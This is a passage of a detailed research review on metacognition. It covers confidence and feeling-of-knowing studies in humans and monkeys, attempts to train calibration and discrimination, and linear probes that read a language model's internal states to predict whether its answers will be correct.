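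In his own experiment, Koriat therefore asked for a judgment on every trial. Thirty students each saw 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second per string. After each string, they named the ink colours of words for 18 seconds, then reported as many of the string's letters as they could. Each correct letter earned a point, but one wrong letter forfeited the points for that string, so participants had a reason to leave out letters they were unsure of. They then estimated their chance of recognising the string and tried to pick it out from eight options.

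| Letters reported | Mean estimate | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 12% |
| 1 | 21% | 53% |
| 2 | 40% | 51% |
| 3 | 64% | 70% |
| 4 | 88% | 90% |

The number of letters that came to mind predicted both the estimate and, less consistently, recognition. The gamma correlation between estimates and recognition averaged 0.55. Participants could have achieved this correlation without any sense of which letters were correct, because 89% of the letters they reported were correct.

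Participants based their estimates of whether they would recognize a string roughly on how many letters they could report, including wrong ones. Among trials with the same number of correct letters, those with more wrong letters had higher estimates in 19 of 20 comparisons, but worse recognition in 15 of 19. On two trials, participants reported four wrong letters with an average estimate of 90%. In both cases, they had given the whole string from the previous trial.

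On this account, people can tell what they know because memory is usually right when it produces anything. Koriat concludes that the correlation between judgments and performance reflects memory more than the monitoring of memory. People can still have metacognitive access. How much comes to mind, and how fast, is information about their own state, and they use it to predict whether they will be right. But this information is indirect, and it stops being useful when what comes to mind is mostly wrong.

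### Questions that most people get wrong

Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, tested the feeling of knowing by collecting questions that mislead people. He gave 36 students 95 general-knowledge questions. They answered if they could, estimated their chance of picking the right answer from four options, and then took the multiple-choice test. Fourteen students named a first Roman emperor, but none gave the right answer, Augustus. Only six offered an original surname for Bob Dylan, but all six correctly said Zimmerman.

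Gamma was 0.49 over all the questions, the kind of result that had supported direct access. Koriat then divided the questions by whether most of the answers to them were right. Gamma was 0.69 for the 52 questions with mostly right answers and −0.05 for the 37 with mostly wrong ones. On these misleading questions, students who felt surest put their chances of choosing correctly at 94% on average but did so only 31% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%.

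This analysis risks circularity because it uses the same answers to classify the questions and to test the judgments. Koriat therefore repeated it using only trials on which a student had given no answer. Gamma was 0.50 for the questions that other students mostly got right and still −0.05 for the misleading ones. Other students' answers to a question thus predicted how accurate the feeling of knowing was among students who gave no answer.

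In another experiment, 30 students had five seconds to judge their feeling of knowing for each question before any deliberate search, and the test offered only two options per question. Koriat matched the misleading questions with questions that drew as many answers, but mostly correct ones, and added a third set for which few people could offer any answer. The results cover only trials in which no answer came to mind in time.

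| Questions | Mean estimate | Answers recognised | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many answers, mostly right | 76.1% | 73.3% | 0.31 |
| Many answers, mostly wrong | 76.4% | 43.9% | −0.18 |
| Few answers | 58.7% | 45.1% | 0.02 |

Students' estimates were almost the same for the two sets of questions that drew many answers, although recognition differed by 29 percentage points. They felt much surer about the misleading questions than about those that drew few answers, although they did about equally badly on both. Within the misleading set, the stronger the feeling, the more likely the student was to choose the wrong option.

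Koriat sought out misleading questions and used popular wrong answers as the wrong options, so little can be inferred from the negative gamma about how often the feeling misleads people in ordinary life. It does show that the feeling doesn't come from detecting the right answer in memory, because then people would not have given the misleading questions the same ratings as the others. Koriat also takes the results as evidence against a pure familiarity account, because the accuracy of the fast judgments varied with the quality of the answers that the questions brought to mind.

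One finding fits Koriat's account less well. In the 95-question experiment, students who had just given an answer put their chances at 95% when it was right and 84% when it was wrong, so they had some sense of the difference. Koriat suggests that right answers came to mind more easily and that the students noticed this. He had found earlier that people retrieve correct information faster, but he did not measure speed in this experiment.

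### Confidence as agreement with oneself

Feeling of knowing concerns answers that people cannot recall. *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) extends the argument to people's confidence in an answer they have just chosen from two options.

The model works like a small opinion poll. On meeting a question, a person draws a handful of considerations from memory, which may be facts, associations or hunches. Each one favours one of the two options, and the person chooses the option with more support. Confidence depends on how lopsided the vote was. If p̂ is the share of considerations that favour the chosen option, Koriat measures their consistency as

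consistency = 1 − √(p̂ × (1 − p̂))

With seven considerations, the formula gives 0.51 for a 4–3 vote, 0.65 for a 6–1 vote and 1 for a unanimous vote. It estimates how likely the person is to choose the same answer if the question comes up again, and does not take into account whether that answer is correct.

Koriat assumes that people with similar experience draw on much the same pool of considerations. Suppose 70% of the pool for a question favours option X. A person who draws seven considerations and goes with the majority will choose X 87% of the time. The considerations will split 6–1 or 7–0 for X in 33% of draws, but 6–1 or 7–0 for the other option in only 0.4%. So people who choose the popular answer should usually be more confident than people who choose the unpopular one, whichever answer is right.

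His results support this. In one study, 41 people answered 105 two-option questions, and confidence averaged 71% for majority answers and 65% for minority answers. Gamma between confidence and correctness was 0.47 on questions that most people got right and −0.24 on questions that most people got wrong. When participants answered the same questions again, they repeated 95% of the answers in which they had been more confident and 74% of the others.

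The same pattern appears for attitudes, where there is no correct answer for confidence to track. In studies by Koriat and Adiv, people said several times whether they agreed with statements such as "every problem has a solution", or whether they favoured capital punishment. They were more confident when they gave their usual response than when they departed from it.

The weakest part of the model is the sampling, which nobody observes. Koriat settled on about seven considerations partly because participants could list an average of 3.17 reasons per question, and he assumed they had many others they could not put into words. He also acknowledges that earlier models could easily yield the same predictions. The finding that confidence follows consensus on misleading questions does not depend on these details. Koriat (2024) concludes more generally that confidence monitors how reliable a choice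 is, and monitors its accuracy only indirectly. The same description may fit Yax and Oudeyer's language models, whose confidence tracked the consistency of their outputs outside their training domain.

### Confidence in what one sees

Perceptual tasks allow a stricter test because the experimenter controls exactly what the observer is shown. In *Subjective Confidence in Perceptual Judgments*, Koriat (2011) asked people which of two irregular lines was longer and which of two shapes was larger, and included pairs that most people judge wrongly. On those pairs, people were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

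Caziot and Mamassian (2021), in *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency*, induced the error experimentally. Their 16 observers, including one author, judged whether a striped pattern leaned left or right of vertical. Seeing a strongly tilted pattern for half a second beforehand makes a vertical one appear to lean the other way. The observers also judged whether a patch was red or green, after a similar exposure to a strong colour. They then chose which of the two decisions they were more confident about, which avoids differences in how people use rating scales.

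Confidence was lowest for patterns that looked vertical, rather than for those that were really close to vertical, so it did not follow the truth. The prior exposure shifted the left-or-right decisions by 0.80 and confidence by 0.89, in units of the observer's own sensory noise. For colour, the shifts were 2.14 and 1.78. The difference between the two shifts was not statistically significant in either task.

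A second experiment produced a bias more slowly, by showing mostly left-leaning patterns in some blocks and mostly right-leaning ones in others. Decisions shifted by 0.62 and confidence by 0.57. The equivalent treatment for colour shifted neither decisions nor confidence.

These observers were better at telling the stimuli apart, and mostly faster, on the trials they chose as more confident. They could detect when their perception was noisy but not when it was biased. This distinction matters for any system that has to judge itself. Noise makes its attempts differ from one another, which the system can notice, but a bias affects every attempt in the same way, so someone has to compare the answers with the facts to find it.

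### Memory loss with and without loss of judgment

The experiments described so far use carefully chosen questions or stimuli to separate judgment from memory. Brain injury can also separate them, by damaging one and sparing the other.

Shimamura and Squire (1986), in *Memory and Metamemory*, gave Hart's test to two groups of patients with severe amnesia. One group had Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that follows a lack of vitamin B1, usually after years of heavy drinking. The other group had amnesia from different causes. Both groups had great difficulty learning anything new, but only the Korsakoff patients were also poor at predicting which answers they would recognise. The other patients predicted about as well as healthy people, so severe amnesia does not always impair the feeling of knowing.

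Korsakoff's syndrome often involves damage to the frontal lobes and to deeper structures that memory depends on, so frontal damage seemed a likely cause of the patients' inaccurate feeling-of-knowing judgments. In a follow-up, Janowsky, Shimamura and Squire (1989) tested patients whose injuries were confined to the frontal lobes. These patients remembered newly learned sentences reasonably well. But when they had learned the sentences days before, they were worse than healthy people at predicting which missing words they would recognise. Their judgments about general knowledge were normal.

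The amnesic patients could still make accurate feeling-of-knowing judgments despite their poor memory, while the patients with frontal damage made poor judgments although their memory was mostly sound. Neurologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and it is stronger evidence that judgment and memory are separable than either result alone. The amnesic result by itself could mean that judging is easier than remembering and so survives more damage. The frontal result is the weaker of the two because the groups were small and the deficit appeared on one kind of material after one kind of delay.

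Accessibility could explain these results without Hart's monitor, which would sit in the frontal lobes and read a memory store elsewhere. An amnesic patient may recall little, but if what does come to mind is usually right, the amount that comes to mind remains a good guide. A frontal injury could impair the search for clues or the weighing of them. The accessibility account concerns what information the judgment uses, and a separate brain region could use that information as easily as it could use a direct signal from storage.

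### Prefrontal lesions and silenced regions

The early patient studies could not fully rule out that differences in memory had affected the scores for judgment. To address this, Fleming, Ryu and colleagues used the ratio meta-d′/d′ in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (2014). They tested 7 patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, 11 patients with temporal lobe damage, and 19 healthy people. Everyone did a visual task and a memory task and rated their confidence in each answer.

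The three groups performed equally well on the tasks themselves. But on the visual task, the prefrontal patients' ratio had a 95% confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.64, well below the value of 1 that an ideal observer would reach. Their ratio on the memory task was normal, with an interval of 0.78 to 1.29. The patients with temporal lobe damage had normal ratios on both tasks.

The study had only seven patients, and the interval for memory is wide enough to include a modest deficit. But the intervals for the two tasks do not overlap, and because the groups had similar d′, the ratio's slight dependence on performance is unlikely to explain the gap. The result also counts against a single faculty of self-knowledge, because the same patients could judge their memories but could not properly judge what they saw.

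Patients' brains may have reorganised since the injury, and nobody measured their metacognition beforehand. Experiments on monkeys avoid both problems, because researchers can silence a region for a few hours and compare each animal with itself. In *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates*, Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues (2017) showed two macaques a series of pictures and then a test picture. The monkey indicated whether the test picture had been in the series and then placed a bet. A high bet earned a large reward if the monkey was right, and a low bet earned a small but certain reward. A monkey with metacognitive access should bet high mainly when it is right.

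Brain scans identified two frontal regions that were active when the monkeys bet well, and the researchers silenced each in turn with an injected drug. Silencing area 9 disrupted bets about pictures from early in the series, while silencing the region in area 6 disrupted bets about recent pictures. Neither injection made the monkeys worse at recognising the pictures. In 2018, Miyamoto and colleagues silenced area 10, at the front of the brain, and found that the monkeys bet badly on pictures they had never seen but normally on familiar ones. Recognition was again unaffected.

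These results come from only two animals, but they are the cleanest evidence in this section that judgment can fail while memory stays intact. The animals, the task and the stored memories were the same, and only the bets got worse. The results also divide judgment more finely than the human lesions do, because different regions were needed to judge old memories, recent memories and the absence of a memory.

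### Magnetic stimulation

Researchers can briefly disturb a brain region in healthy people with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses a magnetic coil held against the head. In *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal cortex impairs metacognitive visual awareness* (2010), Rounis, Maniscalco and colleagues applied it to both sides of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the upper front of the brain. Their 20 participants judged the positions of two briefly flashed shapes and rated how clearly they had seen them. The researchers adjusted the difficulty to keep accuracy steady. After stimulation, the ratings distinguished correct from incorrect judgments less well, because participants gave lower ratings to shapes they had identified correctly.

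Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017) tried to replicate this in two experiments, one comparing separate groups and the other comparing the same people across conditions. They also added stimulation of a control site. Neither experiment showed an impairment. They had excluded participants whose data they considered unsuitable for signal detection analysis, because extreme response rates make its estimates unstable. When they put those participants back, they found a significant impairment, which they regarded as an artefact.

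Ruby, Maniscalco and colleagues (2018) replied in *On a "failed" attempt to manipulate visual metacognition with transcranial magnetic stimulation to prefrontal cortex*, using simulations to argue that the exclusions were unnecessary and that the design changes had made a real effect harder to detect. Their argument defends the original result from refutation without confirming it. Because the effect's presence depends on the exclusion rule, a larger study is needed. Until then, the lesion and silencing experiments are better evidence.

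Other stimulation studies have changed people's average confidence. According to Rahnev's review, a burst of three pulses to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex lowered confidence without affecting accuracy, and a single pulse there raised it. Such a shift, like the difference between B and C, may leave discrimination intact.

Stimulating the visual cortex made people less accurate but more confident. Rahnev uses signal detection theory to explain this as variance neglect, in which the observer mistakes noise for strong evidence. Suppose the evidence has a spread of 1 and the two means are 2 apart, so that accuracy is 84%. If the observer reports high confidence whenever the evidence falls more than 1.5 from the cutoff, that happens on 31% of trials. If stimulation doubles the spread and the observer keeps the same boundaries, accuracy falls to 69%, but high-confidence reports rise to 51%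 because the noisier evidence lands far from the cutoff more often.

### From damage to training

Fleming and Daw complain that explanations of these dissociations have often relied on ad hoc assumptions, and they propose a single model for intact and impaired self-evaluation. In their model, a person receives two correlated, noisy samples of evidence about the same thing. One determines the answer and the other determines confidence. Adding noise to the confidence sample makes confidence worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones but doesn't change accuracy, as in the seven prefrontal patients. If the confidence sample is the less noisy one, the person can recognise an error just after making it.

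In the model, practice could improve judgment alone by reducing the noise in the confidence sample and leaving the other sample unchanged. But evidence from injury cannot show that practice does this. It shows that damage to some parts of the brain impairs judgment and spares answering, which does not establish that training those parts would improve judgment. If healthy people's judgments are limited by what comes to mind, and not by the region that evaluates it, then training that region would achieve little.

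A surgical cut or an injected drug affects one area of the brain, whereas practice can change any connection that contributes to the result, including those that produce the answers. The monkeys' recognition survived the inactivation of a frontal region, but we cannot infer from this whether months of training on bets alone would have left their recognition unchanged.

Koriat's work suggests that memory may affect judgment more strongly than judgment affects memory. His model explicitly predicts that if people judge what they know by how much comes to mind, anything that improves the quality of their memories should also improve their judgments, even without training in judgment. A course that raises both accuracy and discrimination may therefore have taught people only the subject, so a study of metacognitive training has to hold performance steady or measure it closely. Feedback can give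 people information that they cannot get from introspection. Someone who learns that their confident answers about Roman emperors are usually wrong can lower their confidence next time, even if they still cannot recall the right answers.

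## Attempts to train human confidence judgments

Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, gave people feedback on their confidence while holding their accuracy steady. They reported that participants got better at judging their own answers, but other researchers dispute what the participants learned.

### Eight sessions of feedback

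Participants worked online. On each trial they saw two words or two abstract shapes, decided which had the brighter lines, and rated their confidence from 1 ("very low") to 4 ("very high"). The first session measured their performance before training. Eight training sessions of 270 trials each followed, and a final session repeated the first. The first and final sessions also included a memory task, in which participants picked which of two images they had studied earlier. They didn't practise this task during training, so it tested whether any benefit would carry over.

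Software adjusted the images to keep each person at about 75% correct, dimming them after a few right answers and brightening them after a mistake. Someone who improved at the task therefore saw harder images and still got about 75% right.

Everyone received points after every 27 trials. The 32 people in the control group earned points for the level of difficulty they had reached. The other 29 earned points for how well their confidence matched the accuracy of their answers, scored as one minus the Brier score. Ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 counted as probabilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so a 4 on a right answer or a 1 on a wrong one earned the most points. Both groups rated their confidence throughout and earned about the same amount of money, so differences in motivation are unlikely to explain the results.

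Task performance, measured by d′, was the same before and after training in both groups. Brier scores improved in the group that received feedback on confidence and got worse in the control group. Metacognitive efficiency, the ratio meta-d′/d′, rose only in the trained group. The evidence for a difference between groups was weaker for efficiency (p = 0.011) than for the Brier score (p < 0.001). The trained group also became much more confident on average.

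Brier scores improved by a similar amount on the memory task. A Bayesian analysis favoured equal improvement on the two tasks by about ten to one. But when Carpenter and colleagues analysed efficiency alone, they could not tell whether the gain had carried over to memory. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so participants may have transferred only a better way of using the rating scale. If training had strengthened a single faculty behind both tasks, the people who gained most on one should also have gained most on the other. The study found no sign of this, although a group of 29 is too small to rule out a modest link.

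### Learning the rating scale

Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, reanalysed the data and found that the improvement came too early for eight sessions of practice to explain it. Efficiency rose between the initial test and the first training session. From then until the final test, the trained group gained no more than the control group. Average confidence jumped between the last five trials of the initial test and the first five trials of training.

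Between those sessions, the researchers had begun to reward participants with points and had told the trained group what the ratings meant. In a task with two options, someone who guesses is right half the time, so during the initial test a rating of 1 naturally meant about a 50% chance of being right. Under the points rule, a 1 meant the person was certain they had made a mistake, which people rarely are in a task like this. The trained group therefore had good reason to stop using the lower half of the scale.

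To see how much this matters for the Brier score, suppose someone is right 75% of the time and gives every answer the same rating, and so has no discrimination. The table shows this person's average score under the original rule and under the one Rouy and colleagues used in their own experiment, where ratings run from 50% to 100%.

| Rating given every time | Probability, original rule | Average score | Probability, revised rule | Average score |
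|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.64 | 67% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.81 | 83% | 0.81 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.75 | 100% | 0.75 |

Under the original rule, this person could raise their score from 0.64 to 0.81 just by giving a rating of 3 instead of 2, but the same change gains nothing under the revised rule. Some of the improvement in Brier score may therefore have come from participants learning how the researchers would convert their ratings into probabilities.

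It is less obvious how using the scale differently could raise efficiency. Rouy and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to apply two ratings consistently than four, and inconsistent ratings lower the ratio. Rahnev also found that the ratio rises somewhat when people use higher ratings. Carpenter and colleagues had tested this objection by simulating an upward shift in the initial ratings. The shift improved the calibration score but lowered efficiency, whereas efficiency rose in the experiment. But the simulation only moved existing ratings up the scale, so it did not test what happens when people also become more consistent in assigning them.

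Rouy and colleagues then repeated the training with points in every session and the revised rule throughout. They had committed in advance to stop recruiting once the evidence for or against a training effect reached five to one, which happened after 18 people. Efficiency did not rise, and the data were about six times more likely if training had no effect than if it had one.

The replication provides only moderate evidence. The researchers trained a new group but compared it with the original control group, whose members had received no points in their initial test. The new group also started with somewhat higher efficiency, so it may have had less room to improve. Even so, the original claim that discrimination improved depends on a rise in efficiency that disappeared when the researchers removed two plausible alternative explanations. The replication tested efficiency, so it leaves open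 whether people can learn to give better-calibrated ratings.

### Feedback on the answers themselves

Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, tested a simpler kind of feedback on many more people. In two experiments with 518 adults in total, about half the participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. Their confidence became better calibrated, and they became less biased towards one of the two responses. But even after seven days of training, feedback had improved neither their task performance nor how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

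These findings conflict less than they seem to. Carpenter and colleagues and Haddara and Rahnev agree that feedback can improve calibration. They disagree about discrimination, but they also gave different feedback. People who get a score for their confidence know what the experimenter wants them to improve, whereas people told "wrong" may only try harder at the task. But feedback after each trial contains more information than a score for 27 trials, because people can see which of their confident answers were wrong. If they could easily learn better discrimination from this experience, some improvement should have appeared in a study as large as Haddara and Rahnev's.

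Rouy and colleagues contradict the original study, because they measured the same quantity after nearly the same training. Their result agrees with Haddara and Rahnev's.

### Learning what 80% means

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgments each about general-knowledge questions. After each session, participants saw a graph of their stated probabilities against how often they had been right, and discussed it with an experimenter for five to ten minutes. Their calibration improved considerably, but nearly all of the improvement came immediately after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern.

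The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before training. Both findings make sense if much of what participants learned was how to translate a feeling into a number. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, describe poor translation as one possible source of miscalibration. Another possible source is that people look for reasons to support their chosen answer and neglect reasons against it. Showing people a graph of their past results can correct the translation fairly quickly, but the correction will work on a new task only if the same feeling goes with the same accuracy there.

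Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, looked for training that would affect discrimination. Their participants made probability judgments about art history. One group received feedback on how accurate their judgments had been, and became less overconfident but discriminated no better. Another group received information about art, and discriminated better but became more overconfident.

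This is a clear double dissociation, but the discrimination came from learning about the subject. In an earlier experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, which Stone and Opel describe, people who had studied samples of European and American handwriting were better at discriminating between the two than people who had not. They also answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 51% for the others. The training had taught them to recognise handwriting, so the experiment does not show that discrimination can improve while accuracy stays the same.

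Telling people how well they discriminate does not seem to help. Benson and Önkal gave people predicting football results feedback on either their calibration or their discrimination. Feedback on calibration improved calibration, but feedback on discrimination improved nothing. We would expect this from Murphy's decomposition, because a discrimination score gives people no new information about the matches.

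Sharp, Cutler and Penrod found the reverse in 1988, when feedback on performance improved discrimination and left calibration unchanged. Stone and Opel suspect that the improvement was an artefact, because participants could skip questions, which left few judgments per person, and feedback may have encouraged people to use a wider variety of probabilities. Using more values can raise a discrimination score even if the person has learned nothing about which answers are right.

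### Faces, memory patients and reminders

Outside these tasks, researchers have often trained something broader than confidence. In *Face matching and metacognition*, Kramer (2023) asked whether training people to do a task better would also make them better at judging their performance. His 220 participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person and rated their confidence. Halfway through, 113 of them read 15 slides that taught them to compare features one by one, especially ears and facial marks. The others read slides about conflict resolution.

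The training had raised accuracy by about six percentage points in earlier research, but it did not do so here. Overall accuracy fell from 68.2% to 66.0%, with no significant difference between the groups. The training also had no detectable effect on how well people's confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. Because the training did not improve face matching, the experiment could not test whether greater skill would have improved confidence judgments.

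Kramer found that people who were better at matching faces had more informative confidence, even when he measured their ability with a separate test. One explanation is that people need the same skills to do the task and to monitor their performance. Another is that confidence is more informative whenever a person does well, because performance itself affects the measure. If the first explanation is right, training in the task should also improve confidence judgments, but Kramer's correlations cannot show that it would.

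In *The Efficacy of a Metacognitive Training Program in Amnestic Mild Cognitive Impairment*, Bampa, Moraitou and colleagues (2024) studied patients whose memory and other abilities had declined but who did not have dementia. They randomly assigned 22 patients to metacognitive training and 23 to cognitive exercises, both for ten weekly one-hour sessions. Six months later, the metacognitive group had better cognitive flexibility and immediate visual recall, used more strategies, and had more favourable beliefs about their own attention. The exercise group's gains had begun to fade by three months.

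This suggests that metacognitive training can improve performance. But "metacognitive" here covers more than knowing whether an answer is right. These programmes teach people how and when to use memory strategies, and a patient who adopts a better strategy may remember more without getting better at detecting errors. Pandemic restrictions also reduced the trial from a planned 62 patients to 45.

Training that directly targets people's estimates of their own memory can be very short. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, Ngai and Gilbert (2026) asked people to remember where to drag certain numbered circles on a screen. Participants could rely on memory for 10 points per correct circle, or set reminders for fewer points per circle. Someone who remembers 60% of the circles unaided and all of them with reminders should choose reminders only when each correct circle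 would still earn more than 6 points. People usually choose reminders too often.

In five practice trials, Ngai and Gilbert asked some participants to predict how well they would do and then told them how well they had done. These participants' later estimates were better calibrated, and their choices about reminders came closer to the best strategy. Both results replicated in a second experiment with 416 people, where making predictions without feedback did not help. An earlier study, *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting* (Engeler and Gilbert, 2020), used nine training trials and improved calibration without changing how people used reminders. Ngai and Gilbert added a small payment for good choices and used a more sensitive version of the task, so it is unclear which change mattered.

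These studies measured only participants' estimates of their overall performance. Participants could correct those estimates by learning that they usually remember three circles out of five, without learning to tell which three they remembered.

### Practice and underconfidence

Practice can also improve performance while worsening calibration. Koriat, Sheffer and Ma'ayan (2002), in *Comparing objective and subjective learning curves*, had people study word pairs and take a test on them several times. While studying each pair, participants estimated their chance of recalling it later, which psychologists call a judgment of learning. In the first round, their estimates were close to their recall or slightly too high. From the second round on, recall improved much more than the estimates, and people became clearly underconfident. The underconfidence appeared even when the researchers told participants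 which answers were right or paid them for good performance.

Finn and Metcalfe proposed that people judge each pair by remembering whether they got it right on the last test. That memory is a useful guide to which pairs are easy, but it doesn't reflect anything they have learned since. In a 2007 experiment, they had people study some pairs once before the first test and five times before the second, and other pairs five times and then once. Recall on the second test was about the same for both, but people gave lower estimates for the pairs they had studied only once before the first test.

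Suppose a student recalls 40 of 100 pairs on a first test. After more study, she recalls the same 40 on a second test, plus 30 of the 60 she had missed. If, before the second test, she put her chance of recall at 90% for each pair she had recalled the first time and 20% for each of the rest, her average estimate would be 48%, although she gets 70% right. Her AUROC would still be 0.79. Relying on her memory of the first test helps her predict which answers will be right, but makes her far too pessimistic overall. Koriat, Sheffer and Ma'ayan likewise found that discrimination improved with practice as calibration worsened.

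Scheck and Nelson (2005) proposed instead that people start from an estimate somewhere below the middle of the scale and adjust it too little. This would make them overconfident about hard items and underconfident about easy ones, so they would become underconfident as practice made the items easier. As this explanation predicts, Scheck and Nelson found no underconfidence for difficult items. The two mechanisms are compatible, because a person could use the last test to rank the pairs and still give estimates too close to the starting point.

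Practice does not always cause underconfidence or improve discrimination. In *Metacognitive Confidence Increases with, but Does Not Determine, Visual Perceptual Learning*, people became better at a visual task and their confidence rose with their performance, but they became no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In *Improvements to visual working memory performance with practice and feedback*, people's knowledge of their own performance did improve. On the measure closest to calibration, all the improvement came between the initial test and the first practice session, much as in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments.

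### When making a judgment changes the memory

Most of this research assumes that asking people for a judgment does not affect what they remember. To test this, researchers give two groups the same material and ask only one for judgments of learning. In a 2018 meta-analysis of such experiments, Double, Birney and Walker found that making the judgments improved memory for lists of single words and for pairs of related words, such as "doctor" and "nurse". It did not reliably help with unrelated pairs.

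Soderstrom, Clark and colleagues (2015) attribute the benefit to the evidence people use to make the judgment. To judge whether they will remember "doctor–nurse", people consider how the words are related, which strengthens the link that later helps them recall the second word. An unrelated pair has no such link to strengthen. Myers, Rhodes and Hausman (2020) tested this explanation by changing the final test. Judgments helped when people saw the first word of a related pair and had to supply the second, but not when they had to recall words without a cue. This fits the explanation, because a stronger link between two words helps little when neither word is shown.

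Mitchum, Kelley and Fox (2016) proposed that the judgments change what people try to learn. When a list mixes easy and hard pairs, judging each one makes people notice the difference. They may then give up on the hard pairs and concentrate on the easy ones, which would improve memory for the easy pairs at the expense of the hard ones. The extra attention people pay to an item when asked any question about it may also contribute, but it does not explain why unrelated pairs benefit so little.

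Judging one's memory can change first-order accuracy even without feedback. If a study compares people who make such judgments with people who do not, a difference in performance might come from the judgments themselves. Carpenter and colleagues avoided this problem by having both groups rate their confidence on every trial.

### What human training has improved

*Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities*, a broader survey by Zhai, Yang and colleagues, is more encouraging about training discrimination. It combined 46 articles covering 5,618 participants and found average improvements of 0.62 standard deviations in metacognitive efficiency, 0.49 in bias and 0.33 in sensitivity. On these figures, efficiency is the easiest of the three to train.

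The average combines very different kinds of training and includes non-randomised studies. Pooling studies also cannot remove a confound in the originals, such as a change in the meaning of the rating scale. Zhai and colleagues report an effect of 0.63 for questionnaires and similar assessments, but a person can agree that they often check their work without knowing which of their answers are wrong. Fleur, Bredeweg and van den Bos (2021), in *Metacognition*, note that it is unclear how far questionnaires and behavioural tasks measure the same thing.

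Meditation may be a better candidate for improving discrimination. Baird and colleagues (2014) found that two weeks of meditation made people's confidence about their memories more accurate, but not their confidence in a perceptual task. Böckler and Singer (2022) found that nine months of mindfulness-based training had no effect on metacognition in perceptual tasks. These results are compatible if meditation has a narrow benefit, limited to memory.

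Calibration is the component that training has clearly improved in humans. It has improved on general-knowledge questions, perceptual tasks and estimates of memory, often after very little feedback and without any gain in accuracy. Discrimination has improved when people learned more about the subject, which usually improves their answers too. When researchers held performance steady, the main evidence for better discrimination was the gain in efficiency that Rouy and colleagues could not reproduce. A larger replication, with its own control group and the same scale and rewards in every session, could show whether any of that gain was real.

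## Reading correctness from a language model's internal states

People who cannot tell which of their answers are right may lack the information to do so. Researchers can check whether a language model has this information by reading its activations. If the activations already distinguish right answers from wrong ones, training might only have to connect that distinction to what the model reports, and could leave the answers unchanged.

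### How to build a probe

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each computing new activations from those of the layer before. To build a correctness probe, researchers ask the model many questions and mark its answers. For each question, they record the activations at one layer and one fixed position, such as the last token of the question. They then fit a classifier that predicts from these activations whether the answer was right, and test it on new questions.

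Most correctness probes are linear, which means that they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, find the weights in a very simple way. They average the activations for the questions a model answered correctly, do the same for those it answered wrongly, and subtract the average for wrong answers from the average for right ones. The result, w, is a direction in the space of activations. For a new question with activations h, the probe computes

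score = (h − m) · w / |w|

where m is the midpoint between the two averages and |w| is the length of w. A positive score means that h lies closer to the average for right answers.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0) and m is (2, 1). A new question with activations (2.5, 4) gets a positive score, so the probe predicts a right answer. The second activation makes no difference because it has the same average in both groups. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the calculation is the same.

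A linear probe is deliberately weak because a more powerful classifier might succeed by finding patterns that the model itself has no simple way of using, and we would then learn less about the model.

### Predicting success from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six open models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. They applied probes to the activations at the end of the question, before the model had generated anything, so the probes could not succeed by checking an answer. They fitted the probes on TriviaQA, a large collection of general-knowledge questions, then tested them on other kinds of questions without refitting.

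The probe was compared with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier given only the text of the question. The classifier used a numerical summary of the question produced by a separate OpenAI model, so it had no access to the activations of the model that answered. The table gives AUROCs for two of the six models.

| Test questions | Llama 3.3 70B: probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence | Mistral 7B: probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
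|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 | 0.796 | 0.846 | 0.570 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 | 0.760 | 0.673 | 0.625 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 | 0.880 | 0.710 | 0.705 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 | 0.782 | 0.493 | 0.617 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 | 0.645 | 0.638 | 0.558 |
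| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 | 0.579 | 0.559 | 0.525 |

On TriviaQA itself, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. It had presumably learned which trivia topics a model does badly on, which helps little with birth years or cities. The probe transferred much better, beating the text classifier in 23 of 24 comparisons on the four sets between TriviaQA and the word problems. It also needed few examples. Training on 160 marked questions gave robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of about 48,500.

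None of the three methods scored above 0.61 on the word problems for any model. But probes fitted and tested on the same kind of question worked reasonably well on every set, so the failure was in transferring from trivia to mathematics.

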